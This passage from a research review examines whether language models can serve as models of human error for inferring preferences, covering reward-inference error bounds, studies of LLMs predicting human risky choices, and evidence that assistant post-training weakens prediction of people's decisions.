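How useful this bound is depends on c. For a Boltzmann choice between two options with b = 1, the curvature is P(A) × (1 − P(A)). This shrinks as the choice becomes more certain, so choices that people almost always make the same way reveal little about how strong the preference is. The bound on the squared error is about 19 times D if the utility difference can be anything from −2 to 2, and about 113 times D if it can be anything from −4 to 4.

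Log-concavity requires, roughly, that an action that becomes less attractive as a reward rises should not become attractive again as the reward rises further. For example, making chocolate better should never make someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that this plausible condition fails in a simple case, a grid of nine squares where going up was best when a reward was below 4 or above 6 but not in between. They warn that someone who relies on the bound where the condition fails could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

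Their experiments support the optimistic reading. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled play and treated it as the true human policy. They then tried to infer the pad's position using models that ranged from near-optimal play to the human policy itself. The error shrank as the model got closer to the human policy, and no small modelling mistake led to a terrible inference. However, the unknown reward was a single number, the pad's position, and the researchers had merged ten people's play into one policy.

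Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure the distance between two reward functions by comparing their numerical values. Doubling every reward changes this distance without changing any decision, and two reward functions with very small values can be close together yet lead to opposite policies. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which is rarely true in practice, and that log-concavity is hard to interpret.

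The two sets of results are compatible, because the worst cases depend on arbitrary Φ terms that cannot appear when an observer is inferring only one number, such as the position of a landing pad. Skalse and Abate suggest limiting the possible rewards as a remedy, provided the true one is still among them. An imperfect model of people's mistakes does less harm when the observer already knows more about what they might want.

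### What this requires of a language model

The theory shows which kinds of accuracy matter when a language model is used as a rationality model, though no fixed level of accuracy would make it safe. The most important is accuracy given the person's goal. Suppose the person with the snacks really prefers fruit. A Boltzmann model fitted to the record wrongly infers a preference for chocolate and then predicts chocolate with probability 0.8, which matches how often the person chooses it. Its negative log-likelihood is 0.50, the noise ceiling. Given the true preference, the same model predicts chocolate with probability 0.2 and scores 1.33. The error in the inferred preference depends on the gap between the two scores, which an ordinary test of prediction never reveals. A language model therefore has to predict well given each goal the person might plausibly have.

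The accuracy of an error model matters most where people with a given goal usually choose the option that serves it worse, because an observer who assumes the Boltzmann model will then infer the reverse of their preference. An observer who misjudges the overall amount of noise can still rank the person's options correctly, but will be too confident or not confident enough.

Small errors also add up when the same choice recurs. Suppose people choose chocolate over fruit with probability 0.8 whichever they prefer, but a language model wrongly estimates 0.7 for those who prefer fruit. An observer who relies on the model and starts with even odds should stay there, since the choices are not evidence of preference. Instead, if a person takes chocolate on 80% of evenings, the odds that they prefer chocolate rise to 1.3 to 1 after ten evenings, 13 to 1 after a hundred, and about 12,000 to 1 after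 a year. An observer with a lot of data needs either a more accurate model or some allowance for the model being wrong.

The model must also account for which options people notice. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping draws attention away from a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer a preference for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In their simulations, mistakes about the available options did no harm on average if the person would have chosen the same thing anyway. The results were worst when the robot assumed the person had rejected the best option but the person had never considered it, and in extreme cases the robot learned the opposite of the true preference.

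### Writing the biases down

A language model would have to improve on existing ways of modelling human error. One existing way is to specify the biases by hand. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and temptation. It models temptation as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so $100 today is preferred. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now, while $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the $110 is preferred. People who discount this way plan to wait for the larger reward, then take the smaller one when it becomes available.

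In their example, a naive walker sets out for lunch at a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated walker foresees the temptation and takes a longer route around the shop. The observer's program considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise, and uses Bayes' rule to infer them together.

In one test, the walker got doughnuts on two of three trips and took the long way to the cafe on the other. A program that did not model temptation inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts. The program of Evans and colleagues gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe, because the detour made sense only for someone avoiding temptation. Of 50 people shown the same trips, 54% also judged that the walker preferred the cafe (margin of error: 7 percentage points). This gives some support to the program's answer,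 but it is also compatible with an even split.

The weakness of this approach is that the programmer has to think of every bias that matters. Recent work covers more of them. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who act sensibly on faulty memories, such as someone who looks for a phone in places where it was never likely to be. From fewer than 100 steps of behaviour in a simulated maze, its method estimated how quickly a person's memory decayed. The observer had to know the form of the memory model and how the maze worked. The method did not infer what the person wanted, only their memory limits and beliefs.

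People may also choose badly because they are still finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If the observer knows only that the viewer's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn which kind of film is best by predicting that the viewer will repeat the latest choice. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that no method can then be guaranteed to recover how much the viewer likes each of the other kinds. A viewer who ends up watching only thrillers gives no sign of whether comedies are a close second. If the viewer instead settles into Boltzmann-rational choices, the observer can infer how much they like each kind from how often they choose it, up to a constant that the observer has to fix in advance,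 though as before it needs to know b.

### Learning the biases from data

The other approach is to learn the rationality model from behaviour. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to take a map and a reward function and predict the actions a person would choose. To infer the reward function, they then adjusted it until the network's output matched the observed behaviour.

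Behaviour alone cannot separate rewards from planners, so they assumed that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. In one version they also supplied the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 demonstrations. In another they supplied no rewards but started the network as a copy of an optimal planner, assuming that people are close to optimal.

The method was tested on twelve kinds of simulated people, including hyperbolic discounters and people overconfident about risks. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an assistant would earn by acting on the inferred reward function.

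| Rationality model | Average over all twelve | Perfectly rational person | Boltzmann-rational person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learned, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Network that assumes optimal behaviour | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimal behaviour | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |
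| Learned, with neither aid | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Learning the biases was better on average than assuming the wrong ones. But an exact planner with the right assumption beat the learned networks by about ten percentage points, because the networks planned imperfectly. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was smaller than the loss from planning with a neural network. A pretrained language model might not need thousands of demonstrations with known rewards, but it could have the same weakness if it describes people's plans only approximately.

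Shah and colleagues also measured how well each version predicted a person's actions on new maps. For the perfectly rational person, the version with neither aid was most accurate, at 72.4%, compared with 63.6% for the one that started near optimal and 25.7% for the exact planner. The exact planner's score understates how well it modeled the person, because several actions are often equally good and it may have picked a different one from the person. Even so, anyone choosing a version by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that recovered almost none of the reward.

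## Do language models predict the errors people make in risky choices and judgements?

Language models show many well-known human biases in their own answers, but they are poor at predicting when real people will depart from the best choice. When researchers asked models from 2024 which of two gambles a person would take, the strongest ones, after reasoning step by step, nearly always named the gamble that pays more on average, even though people often take the other one.

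There was some reason to expect language models to do better, because people write a lot about their mistakes. On internet forums, many people describe selling their shares in a panic or paying for a gym they never visited, and a model that predicted only sensible decisions would predict these posts badly.

Other features of written text work against this. Liu and colleagues point out that editing removes mistakes and faulty logic from books, news articles and blog posts. Text also records people's reasons more often than their choices. Someone who writes about taking a new job usually explains why it suited them, but not which offers they turned down or how likely each employer was to go bankrupt. A model could therefore learn how people justify their decisions without learning how often they choose badly.

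### Making a mistake and predicting one

Researchers test whether language models predict people's errors in two ways. Some ask the model what a person would choose, and others put the question to the model directly and treat its answer as a simulated person's. Many children, for instance, think that 0.35 is larger than 0.5 because 35 is larger than 5. A teacher can predict this mistake without making it, as in the first method, while another child can predict it by answering the question and assuming that everyone else would say the same, as in the second.

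An observer inferring preferences needs accurate predictions, which either route can provide. A model's own biases are useful only if they match people's in direction and size, but a model with no biases of its own might still predict people's biases, as the teacher does. Studies of what models choose for themselves are therefore only indirect evidence of how well they predict people's choices.

### Expected value and prospect theory

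Most of the direct evidence comes from studies of risky choice, in which people choose between options with stated payoffs and probabilities. An option's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so an even chance of $10 or nothing has an expected value of $5.

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people depart from expected value. It replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p) and each payoff x with a subjective value v(x), then adds up w(p) × v(x) across the possible outcomes. In a common version, v(x) is x^α for gains and −λ(−x)^α for losses. An α below 1 means that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. A λ above 1 means that losses matter more than equal gains, which is called loss aversion. With λ = 2, α = 1 and undistorted probabilities, an even chance of winning $15 or losing $10 is worth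 7.5 − 10 = −2.5, so the person refuses the bet even though it gains $2.50 on average.

The decision weights are too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones. For example, a person who treats a 5% chance as 13% and a 95% chance as 79%, and who values money in proportion to its amount, would show prospect theory's fourfold pattern.

| Gamble | Sure alternative | Value of the gamble to this person | Choice |
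|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | Win $5 | $13 | Gamble |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | Win $95 | $79 | Sure win |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | Lose $5 | −$13 | Sure loss |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | Lose $95 | −$79 | Gamble |

The first row resembles buying a lottery ticket and the third resembles buying insurance. In every row the two options have the same expected value, so expected value gives no reason to prefer either.

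Choosing an option with a lower expected value is not always a mistake. Someone who prefers $90 for sure to a 95% chance of $100 may simply dislike risk. Choices that change with the wording are harder to defend. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group of people to imagine they had received $1,000 and could take another $500 or accept an even chance of another $1,000. Most took the $500. A second group imagined they had received $2,000 and had to give up $500 or accept an even chance of losing $1,000. Most gambled, although both groups faced the same choice between ending up with $1,500 for sure and having an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000.

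### Predicting 9,831 choices between gambles

Liu and colleagues tested how well language models predict people's choices, using choices13k, a dataset of 13,006 risky choice problems. Each problem had at least 15 participants, who each answered it five times. They used the 9,831 problems in which participants saw the probabilities and received feedback. They gave four models three tasks: predicting one participant's choice, predicting the percentage of participants who chose each gamble, and choosing as if the model were a participant. A fifth model, Claude 3 Opus, did only the first task because of the cost. The models answered either directly or after step-by-step reasoning.

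The table shows how each model's predictions in the first task correlate with the shares of people choosing each gamble, and with a rule that always picks the higher expected value. For Claude 3 Opus, Liu and colleagues report only the results with reasoning.

| Model | Direct: with people | Direct: with the rule | Reasoning: with people | Reasoning: with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
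| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | – | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule. When two sets of answers are all yes or no, their squared error is the share of cases in which they disagree. The squared error between GPT-4o with reasoning and the rule was 0.028, so GPT-4o predicted the higher-value gamble in 97% of problems. The squared error between people and the rule was 0.258, which is consistent with the majority choosing the higher-value gamble in about 74% of problems.

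GPT-4o with reasoning therefore did little more than calculate expected values, which would be a serious fault in a rationality model. The predictions were all 0 or 1, so an observer who used them as likelihoods would conclude from a single lower-value choice that the person did not want money.

Answering directly made the models' choices less rational without making them more like people's. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's direct answers. The best fit was a mixture in which the model usually treated probabilities accurately but sometimes ignored them, as if a 1% chance and a 99% chance were the same. In earlier work, the same kind of mixture fitted people's choices best, but its second part distorted probabilities along an S-shaped curve instead of ignoring them.

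Changing the task made little difference. When GPT-4o reasoned and then chose for itself, its choices had a correlation of 0.93 with the rule, almost the same as when it predicted a person's choice. Asking for percentages lowered the correlation to 0.85. GPT-4o apparently either had no separate model of how people choose or didn't use one when asked to predict their choices.

When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, it predicted human choices better if Liu and colleagues told it that a monkey was choosing. Its predictions for monkeys had a correlation of 0.63 with human choices, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for its predictions for men and women of various ages. The advantage disappeared when GPT-4o answered directly. The monkey predictions also had a correlation of 0.87 with the expected-value rule, so they were still closer to that rule than to human behaviour.

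The prompt may have encouraged rational predictions by describing a person choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". But an observer who infers preferences also has to ask what someone with a given goal would do, and a good rationality model would still predict mistakes. A stronger objection is that participants could not lose money, because the payment rule in the prompt gave them 10% of their reward as a bonus, or nothing if the reward was negative. For example, in a choice between $0 for sure and an even chance of winning $10 or losing $20, the gamble has an expected value of −$5 but pays an average bonus of 50 cents, while the safe option pays nothing. Some choices that count as irrational in this comparison may therefore have been sensible.

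Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned how people expect others to behave. They cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, in which people predicted that others would be closer to indifferent about risk than they really were. If writers share this expectation, their writing will reflect it. The explanation is plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not collect human predictions for the same gambles, so they could not check whether people would have predicted better than GPT-4o.

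### What models choose for themselves

Many newer models follow expected value even more closely in their own choices. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models chose between a gamble and a sure amount. GPT-5.2 gambled 99% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value and 3% when it had the lower. For the older, smaller GPT-4o mini, the figures were 83% and 54%.

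*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared how 20 language models and 360 people chose between gambles. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all reason before answering, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an expected-value maximizer. Conversational models were less rational, but no frontier model's choices correlated with people's above 0.42. People's choices correlated with expected value at only 0.14, probably because the researchers picked problems that bring out human departures from it. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, so the exact figures may not carry over to other problems.

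Ge and colleagues also found that a model can be more biased than people. Conversational models' choices depended heavily on which gamble came first and on whether the question described gains or losses. People's choices depended much less on either. Replacing a rational model with a less rational one therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions.

Whether models reproduce human errors also depends on the type of question. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 classic psychology questions to 12 models from 2023 and 2024. Six questions concerned preferences, including Kahneman and Tversky's pair about receiving $1,000 or $2,000. The other ten concerned beliefs, such as estimating a probability from evidence, and had correct answers. They asked each question 100 times and classed an answer as human-like if it was irrational and matched the most common human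 response.

Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to preference questions but more rational answers to belief questions. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten belief questions correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly.

This is a problem for using a model's own answers to predict people's. Belief errors are the clearest cases of human error, because the right answer is known, and the more capable models had largely stopped making them. The human-like answers to preference questions may also be less useful than they look. If 70% of people give the common answer and a model gives it every time, the model counts as perfectly human-like but fails to predict the other 30%. The questions are also well known, so the results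 may be in the models' training data.

An overall match can also hide differences in how people and models choose. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, gave 90 gambling decisions to four OpenAI models and compared them with 747 people. GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people did, and more often than the older models. But a prospect theory model fitted to its choices showed no loss aversion, and its choices were less noisy than people's.

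Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, found a similar problem in shopping. They asked 12 models to choose between standard and premium versions of products such as jam, and varied the circumstances, such as whether the shopper was buying a treat or making an ordinary purchase. Every model chose the premium product more often when the context suggested pleasure rather than practicality, as people do. On average, the rate more than doubled.

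According to the theory Sun and colleagues tested, such a context makes people care less about price and more about quality. When they varied prices and descriptions for ten of the models, only 26% of the combinations of model and context showed both changes. A model whose choices shift in the right direction for the wrong reason can mispredict people's choices when the price changes. However, the study compared the models with the theory and earlier experiments, not with people answering the same questions, so some of the mismatch could come from errors in the theory.

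Some human biases are absent or reversed in language models. Tang and Kejriwal's 2024 review, *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, lists 13 human-like biases and heuristics that researchers had found in language models and seven human biases that they had looked for but not found. One of the seven was the reflection effect, the reversal of risk preferences between gains and losses in the fourfold pattern. People usually demand more money to give up something they own than they would pay to get it (the endowment effect), but *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that the models it tested did the opposite.

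### Learning from experience

People often have to learn the odds by trying things out. Researchers study this with "decisions from experience" tasks, in which participants choose repeatedly between the same options and see what each one pays. People tend to give rare events too much weight when they read a description of a gamble, but too little when they learn from experience.

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave such tasks to 110 people and two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one task, a safe option always paid 0, and a risky option paid 1 point nine times in ten and lost 10 points otherwise. The risky option lost 0.1 points on average, yet people chose it 71% of the time over 100 rounds. The models chose it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and how the prompt presented earlier rounds.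 Judged by these overall rates, both people and models neglected the rare loss, and the models did so only somewhat more.

The models made their choices in a very different order from people. Right after the 10-point loss, the models mostly avoided the risky option, but one round later this effect had almost disappeared. Between 78% and 91% of the models' choices matched a strategy of picking whichever option had the best outcome in the previous round, compared with 67% of people's choices.

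People also reacted to the loss in a way that no model did. Those who had just chosen the safe option switched to the risky one 58% of the time after seeing it lose 10 points, compared with 48% after seeing it win 1 point. Those who had just chosen the risky option also switched more often after the loss. A surprise apparently makes people change what they are doing, even when the outcome favoured their last choice. An observer who expected people to avoid the risky option after a big loss could mistake a switch to it for a taste for risk. An observer who learns about a person one choice at a time therefore needs a model that predicts these switches as well as the overall rate of risky choices.

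Findings differ on how the models learn. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, tested five larger models on a task with four decks of cards, two of which lose money in the long run. All five did better than people, and the researchers concluded that the models relied more than people on their accumulated results, which is nearly the opposite of copying the last round's winner. Both findings may be right, because the models and tasks were different. The models did not learn as people do in either study.

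When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of past outcomes, the choices of every frontier model they tested moved closer to people's. However, the models saw the whole list at once, so they did not have to learn over many rounds.

### Newer tests of prediction

These newer studies all test models' own choices, but a model that maximizes expected value could still predict that people won't. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to predict how people had played economic games and answered personality questionnaires.

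Given a player's earlier moves, even the most accurate model, Claude Opus 5, predicted the next move with an average error of 17.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Huang and colleagues also tested how well the models reproduced the spread of people's first moves, scoring them by the average distance the predicted answers would have to move to match the real ones. Resampling the human data gave a score of 2.0, which is about the best a model could achieve. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 24.9 and Claude Opus 5 scored 26.7, no better than the 24.2 of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024. Part of the error arose because the models' predictions varied too little.

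One of the games tests knowledge of bounded rationality almost directly. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the group's average wins. If everyone reasoned perfectly and expected the others to do the same, they would all pick 0. People don't, so a player has to judge how far the others will carry this reasoning. GPT-5.4 won 8% of its sessions against recorded human players, while the older GPT-4.1 won 17%. GPT-5.4 did better on problems from an economics contest, answering 96% correctly compared with 78% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5 won 16% of its sessions and answered 95% of the contest problems correctly, so knowing more economics did not necessarily make a model worse at the game, but it was clearly not enough to make a model good at it.

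*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. In its experiment, 1,100 people made decisions while talking to a chatbot, in simple or complicated conversations. When given the participants' demographic details and transcripts, GPT-4 and GPT-5 simulated the group's biases precisely. This is good evidence that recent models can reproduce human biases in some settings. But the experiment used three well-established scenarios where the direction of the bias was already known, and errors in unfamiliar choices are harder to predict.

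The cross-cultural study *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) tested how well GPT-4o and o1-mini could predict people's lottery choices from their age, gender, education and income. Both models were less accurate in Chinese than in English, even though Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language. The people and their choices were the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the models, which is another reason for caution.

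### How much a general model misses

Sampling noise explains only a small part of the error in Liu and colleagues' results, so the models' predictions could be much better. Even a model that predicted the exact share of the population choosing each gamble would have some error, because each observed share comes from a small group. With at least 15 participants per problem, this adds at most 0.25 / 15, or 0.017, to the squared error. The lowest error for any model predicting a person's choice was 0.114, from Llama 3 70B answering directly.

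Much of this gap comes from the models' overconfidence. The correlations and errors that Liu and colleagues report imply that the human shares had a standard deviation of about 0.22. Always predicting 50% would therefore have given a squared error of about 0.05, less than half that of the best model. Rescaling the models' predictions would correct the overconfidence but not close the whole gap. The best correlation with people, 0.63, corresponds to 40% of the variation in human shares, while at least about 65% is predictable in principle.

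Specialized models find much more of this structure. Joshua Peterson and colleagues published choices13k in 2021 and showed that fairly simple machine-learning models trained on it could capture people's decisions. Another approach starts from BEAST, a psychological theory in which people combine a sense of each option's expected value with a few outcomes they imagine, partly in biased ways. A gamble that wins a small amount nine times in ten will look good in most small samples, even if it otherwise loses disastrously. Hybrids such as BEAST-GB combine features from this theory with a machine-learning algorithm. According to *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025), they have achieved the best results on the largest available datasets.

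The comparison is uneven because the specialized models were trained on thousands of choices of the same kind, while the language models had no such training. It still shows that people's departures from expected value are regular enough to learn. However, specialized models need options described by numbers, and few decisions outside the laboratory come in that form. To extend BEAST to lotteries described in words, the 2025 study used it to label 20,000 artificial numerical choices and trained language models on those first.

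## Does training a model as an assistant make it worse at predicting people?

Assistant training usually makes a language model worse at predicting people when the model can see what they did earlier, but often better at predicting answers to a single question. Nearly all the models that overestimated people's rationality in risky choices were assistants, so their base versions may contain more information about human error than the assistants' answers suggest.

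### Predicting whole experiments

Binz and colleagues tested this on Psych-201, a dataset of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments. It contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants, in tasks ranging from choosing between lotteries to spotting phishing emails. Each transcript records one participant's whole session, so a model predicting the fiftieth response can use the instructions and the first 49 responses.

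The researchers compared base and post-trained models from three open families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo. They set aside a tenth of the participants in each experiment, up to 100 people, and measured each model's negative log-likelihood on those people's responses. The base model predicted the responses better than its post-trained counterpart in almost every comparison.

Binz and colleagues report the gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. The average d was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to process images. All three are below 0.2, which by convention is already a small effect. If both models' scores followed bell curves of the same width, a d of 0.14 would mean that a random score from the reasoning model was worse than one from the base model 54% of the time,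 compared with 50% if there were no difference.

Psych-201 is better evidence that assistant training does some harm than of how much this harm would matter to someone inferring preferences. Some responses are much harder than others for any model to predict, which increases the spread and so lowers d, even if the base model is slightly better on nearly every response. Also, d doesn't measure how much log-likelihood the post-trained models lose, which Hong and colleagues' bound on errors in inferred rewards requires.

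The gap has grown in newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations, so the assistants may have improved too, but by less. The best model overall was an older base model, Qwen2.5-72B, partly because no base versions of that size were available for the latest generations. Its score of 1.557 is equivalent to giving every actual response a probability of 0.21.

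Post-training made models worse at predicting people in every type of experiment, but most of all in psycholinguistics and reasoning. The task in which a participant mistook *seaplane* for an invented word is an example from psycholinguistics. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well there because they are models of human language, and that training for correct reasoning overwrites what they had learned about people's heuristics and biases. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, post-training does the most damage on problems where people give wrong answers, which is where an observer most needs a model of human error.

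Post-trained models were also less accurate at picking the response people gave, so overconfidence alone does not explain the harm. Further training does not necessarily cause it either, since Centaur, a Llama model trained on human choices, predicted people better than its base version.

### Repeated games and single decisions

Shapira and colleagues found a far larger advantage for base models in games that last several rounds. They compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and an assistant from the same developer, at predicting 10,050 human decisions. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a seller who profits from every sale describes products to a buyer over 20 rounds, and the buyer can learn whether to trust the seller. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller exchange price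 offers, and either can walk away.

The remaining two games last ten rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one.

Shapira and colleagues compared each pair of base and post-trained models on each type of game to see which model's predictions correlated better with people's decisions. The base model did better in 213 comparisons and worse in 22. But post-trained models did better at predicting single decisions, both in 2,416 one-shot games and in 1,001 choices between lotteries.

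| Decisions | Base model ahead | Post-trained model ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Persuasion, first round only | 23 | 30 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Negotiation, first round only | 33 | 39 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes, ten rounds | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

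The size of the base models' lead depends partly on which comparisons are counted. Shapira and colleagues dropped a comparison if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the decision words, or if both models' correlations were below 0.3. These rules left 235 of the 480 comparisons in the repeated games, and base models won those by about 10 to 1. Across all 480, they won 380 and lost 100, or about 4 to 1. Neither kind of model predicted people well in bargaining, persuasion or negotiation, where no model reached a correlation of 0.5.

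Base models kept their lead when the prompt changed. They won five times as often as they lost when both models received the same plain text, and the ratio was slightly higher when both received the assistant's chat format. When the prompt told the models to predict what a person had decided, base models won 105 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation and lost 3.

Some assistants' predictions were negatively correlated with what people did. In bargaining, the predictions of the base version of Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.35 with people's decisions, while those of the assistant version had a correlation of −0.36. The assistant version tended to give acceptance a higher probability when people went on to refuse than when they went on to accept.

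The base models' lead also grew with model size. In bargaining, the typical gap in correlation rose from 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. It is unclear whether this continues in today's best models, because their developers do not release the base versions. Another limitation is that the human players faced language models, although in the first three games they were not told so and saw only a name such as "Alice".

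Shapira and colleagues conclude that assistant training gives models a normative bias, meaning they predict the behaviour people endorse rather than what people actually do. This bias should do little harm where people behave roughly as theory recommends. In the one-shot games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The post-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for the base models' predictions.

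The one-shot result is less certain than the win count suggests. In the paper's list of results for individual models, every correlation with people's choices in these games is between −0.13 and 0.16. If the list is right, neither kind of model was useful for predicting the choices. The list also conflicts with the rule about correlations below 0.3, which would have excluded every pair.

The lottery result varies by model family. Among the Qwen pairs that meet the paper's rules, the base model was ahead in 19 of 29 and tied in 3. The Llama results favored the assistants, often by a wide margin. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.67 after post-training. The best base model, Qwen2-72B, had a correlation of 0.81, and the best assistant, Yi-34B-Chat, had 0.82. A plausible reading is that post-training helps most with lotteries when the base model handles the question badly,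 and adds little when it handles it well.

### Why the results differ

In both studies, base models predicted people's decisions better when there was a history of earlier decisions. The results differ for simple choices without such a history. Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in every domain, including risky choice and economic games, while Shapira and colleagues found that it improved predictions for lotteries and one-shot games. The difference probably comes from the methods, because the data overlap. Psych-201 includes the experiment from which Shapira and colleagues took their one-shot games. However, Binz and colleagues report their results by domain, so this one experiment could be an exception within its domain.

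One possible reason is the choice of score, because a model that becomes overconfident can look much worse by negative log-likelihood and unchanged by other measures. In one example from *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025), instruction tuning barely changed Qwen3-14B's accuracy in predicting individuals' answers to a survey about values (from 41.1% to 40.6%) but raised its negative log-likelihood from 1.74 to 4.35.

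The same effect could make an assistant predict worse on lotteries in Psych-201 but better on lotteries when measured by correlation. It cannot explain the results for repeated games, where the assistants also did worse by correlation.

Another difference is that Shapira and colleagues compared predictions with individual decisions in the repeated games, but with the share of people choosing each option in the lotteries and one-shot games. Individual decisions are harder to predict. Suppose that 70% of people accept each offer in one half of a game's offers, and 30% accept each offer in the other half. If a model predicts these shares exactly, its predictions have a correlation of 1 with the shares but only 0.4 with the individual decisions.

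This lowers the scores but should not change which model wins. If chance alone separates each decision from the underlying share, then

correlation with decisions = correlation with shares × (spread of shares / spread of decisions)

The last factor is the same for both models in a pair, so it shrinks their correlations by the same proportion. The first rounds of the repeated games support this conclusion. The researchers also used individual decisions there, and the post-trained models still predicted them better.

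The history of earlier decisions is a better explanation. Post-trained models led in the first round of all three games, but only their lead in bargaining was statistically significant. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining, 31 to 8 in persuasion and 56 to 1 in negotiation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, post-trained models led 20 to 12 in the first three rounds, and base models led 93 to 23 in the next four. The players, rules and scoring method stayed the same, so the growing history is the most obvious cause. In Psych-201, almost every response comes with such a history.

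Sorensen and colleagues offer independent evidence for this explanation. They gave models from three families a series of examples from an unfamiliar source, such as one person's earlier answers, and had them predict the next one. Instruction tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and increased it in 7. On ordinary ability tests in the same format, it increased accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and reduced it in 2. The tuned models could still use examples to infer the task, but they were worse at adjusting to a particular person. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that tuning gives models strong priors that a few examples cannot override.

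Post-training can also hurt predictions about single questions. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) had models predict how a group of people would divide between the possible answers to a question. It combined 20 datasets, including choices13k, and scored predictions on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming an even split and 100 is perfect. Across 13 pairs of models, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but lowered it where they were most divided. For a question with two answers, instruction tuning lowered the score when the split was more even than about 76% to 24%.

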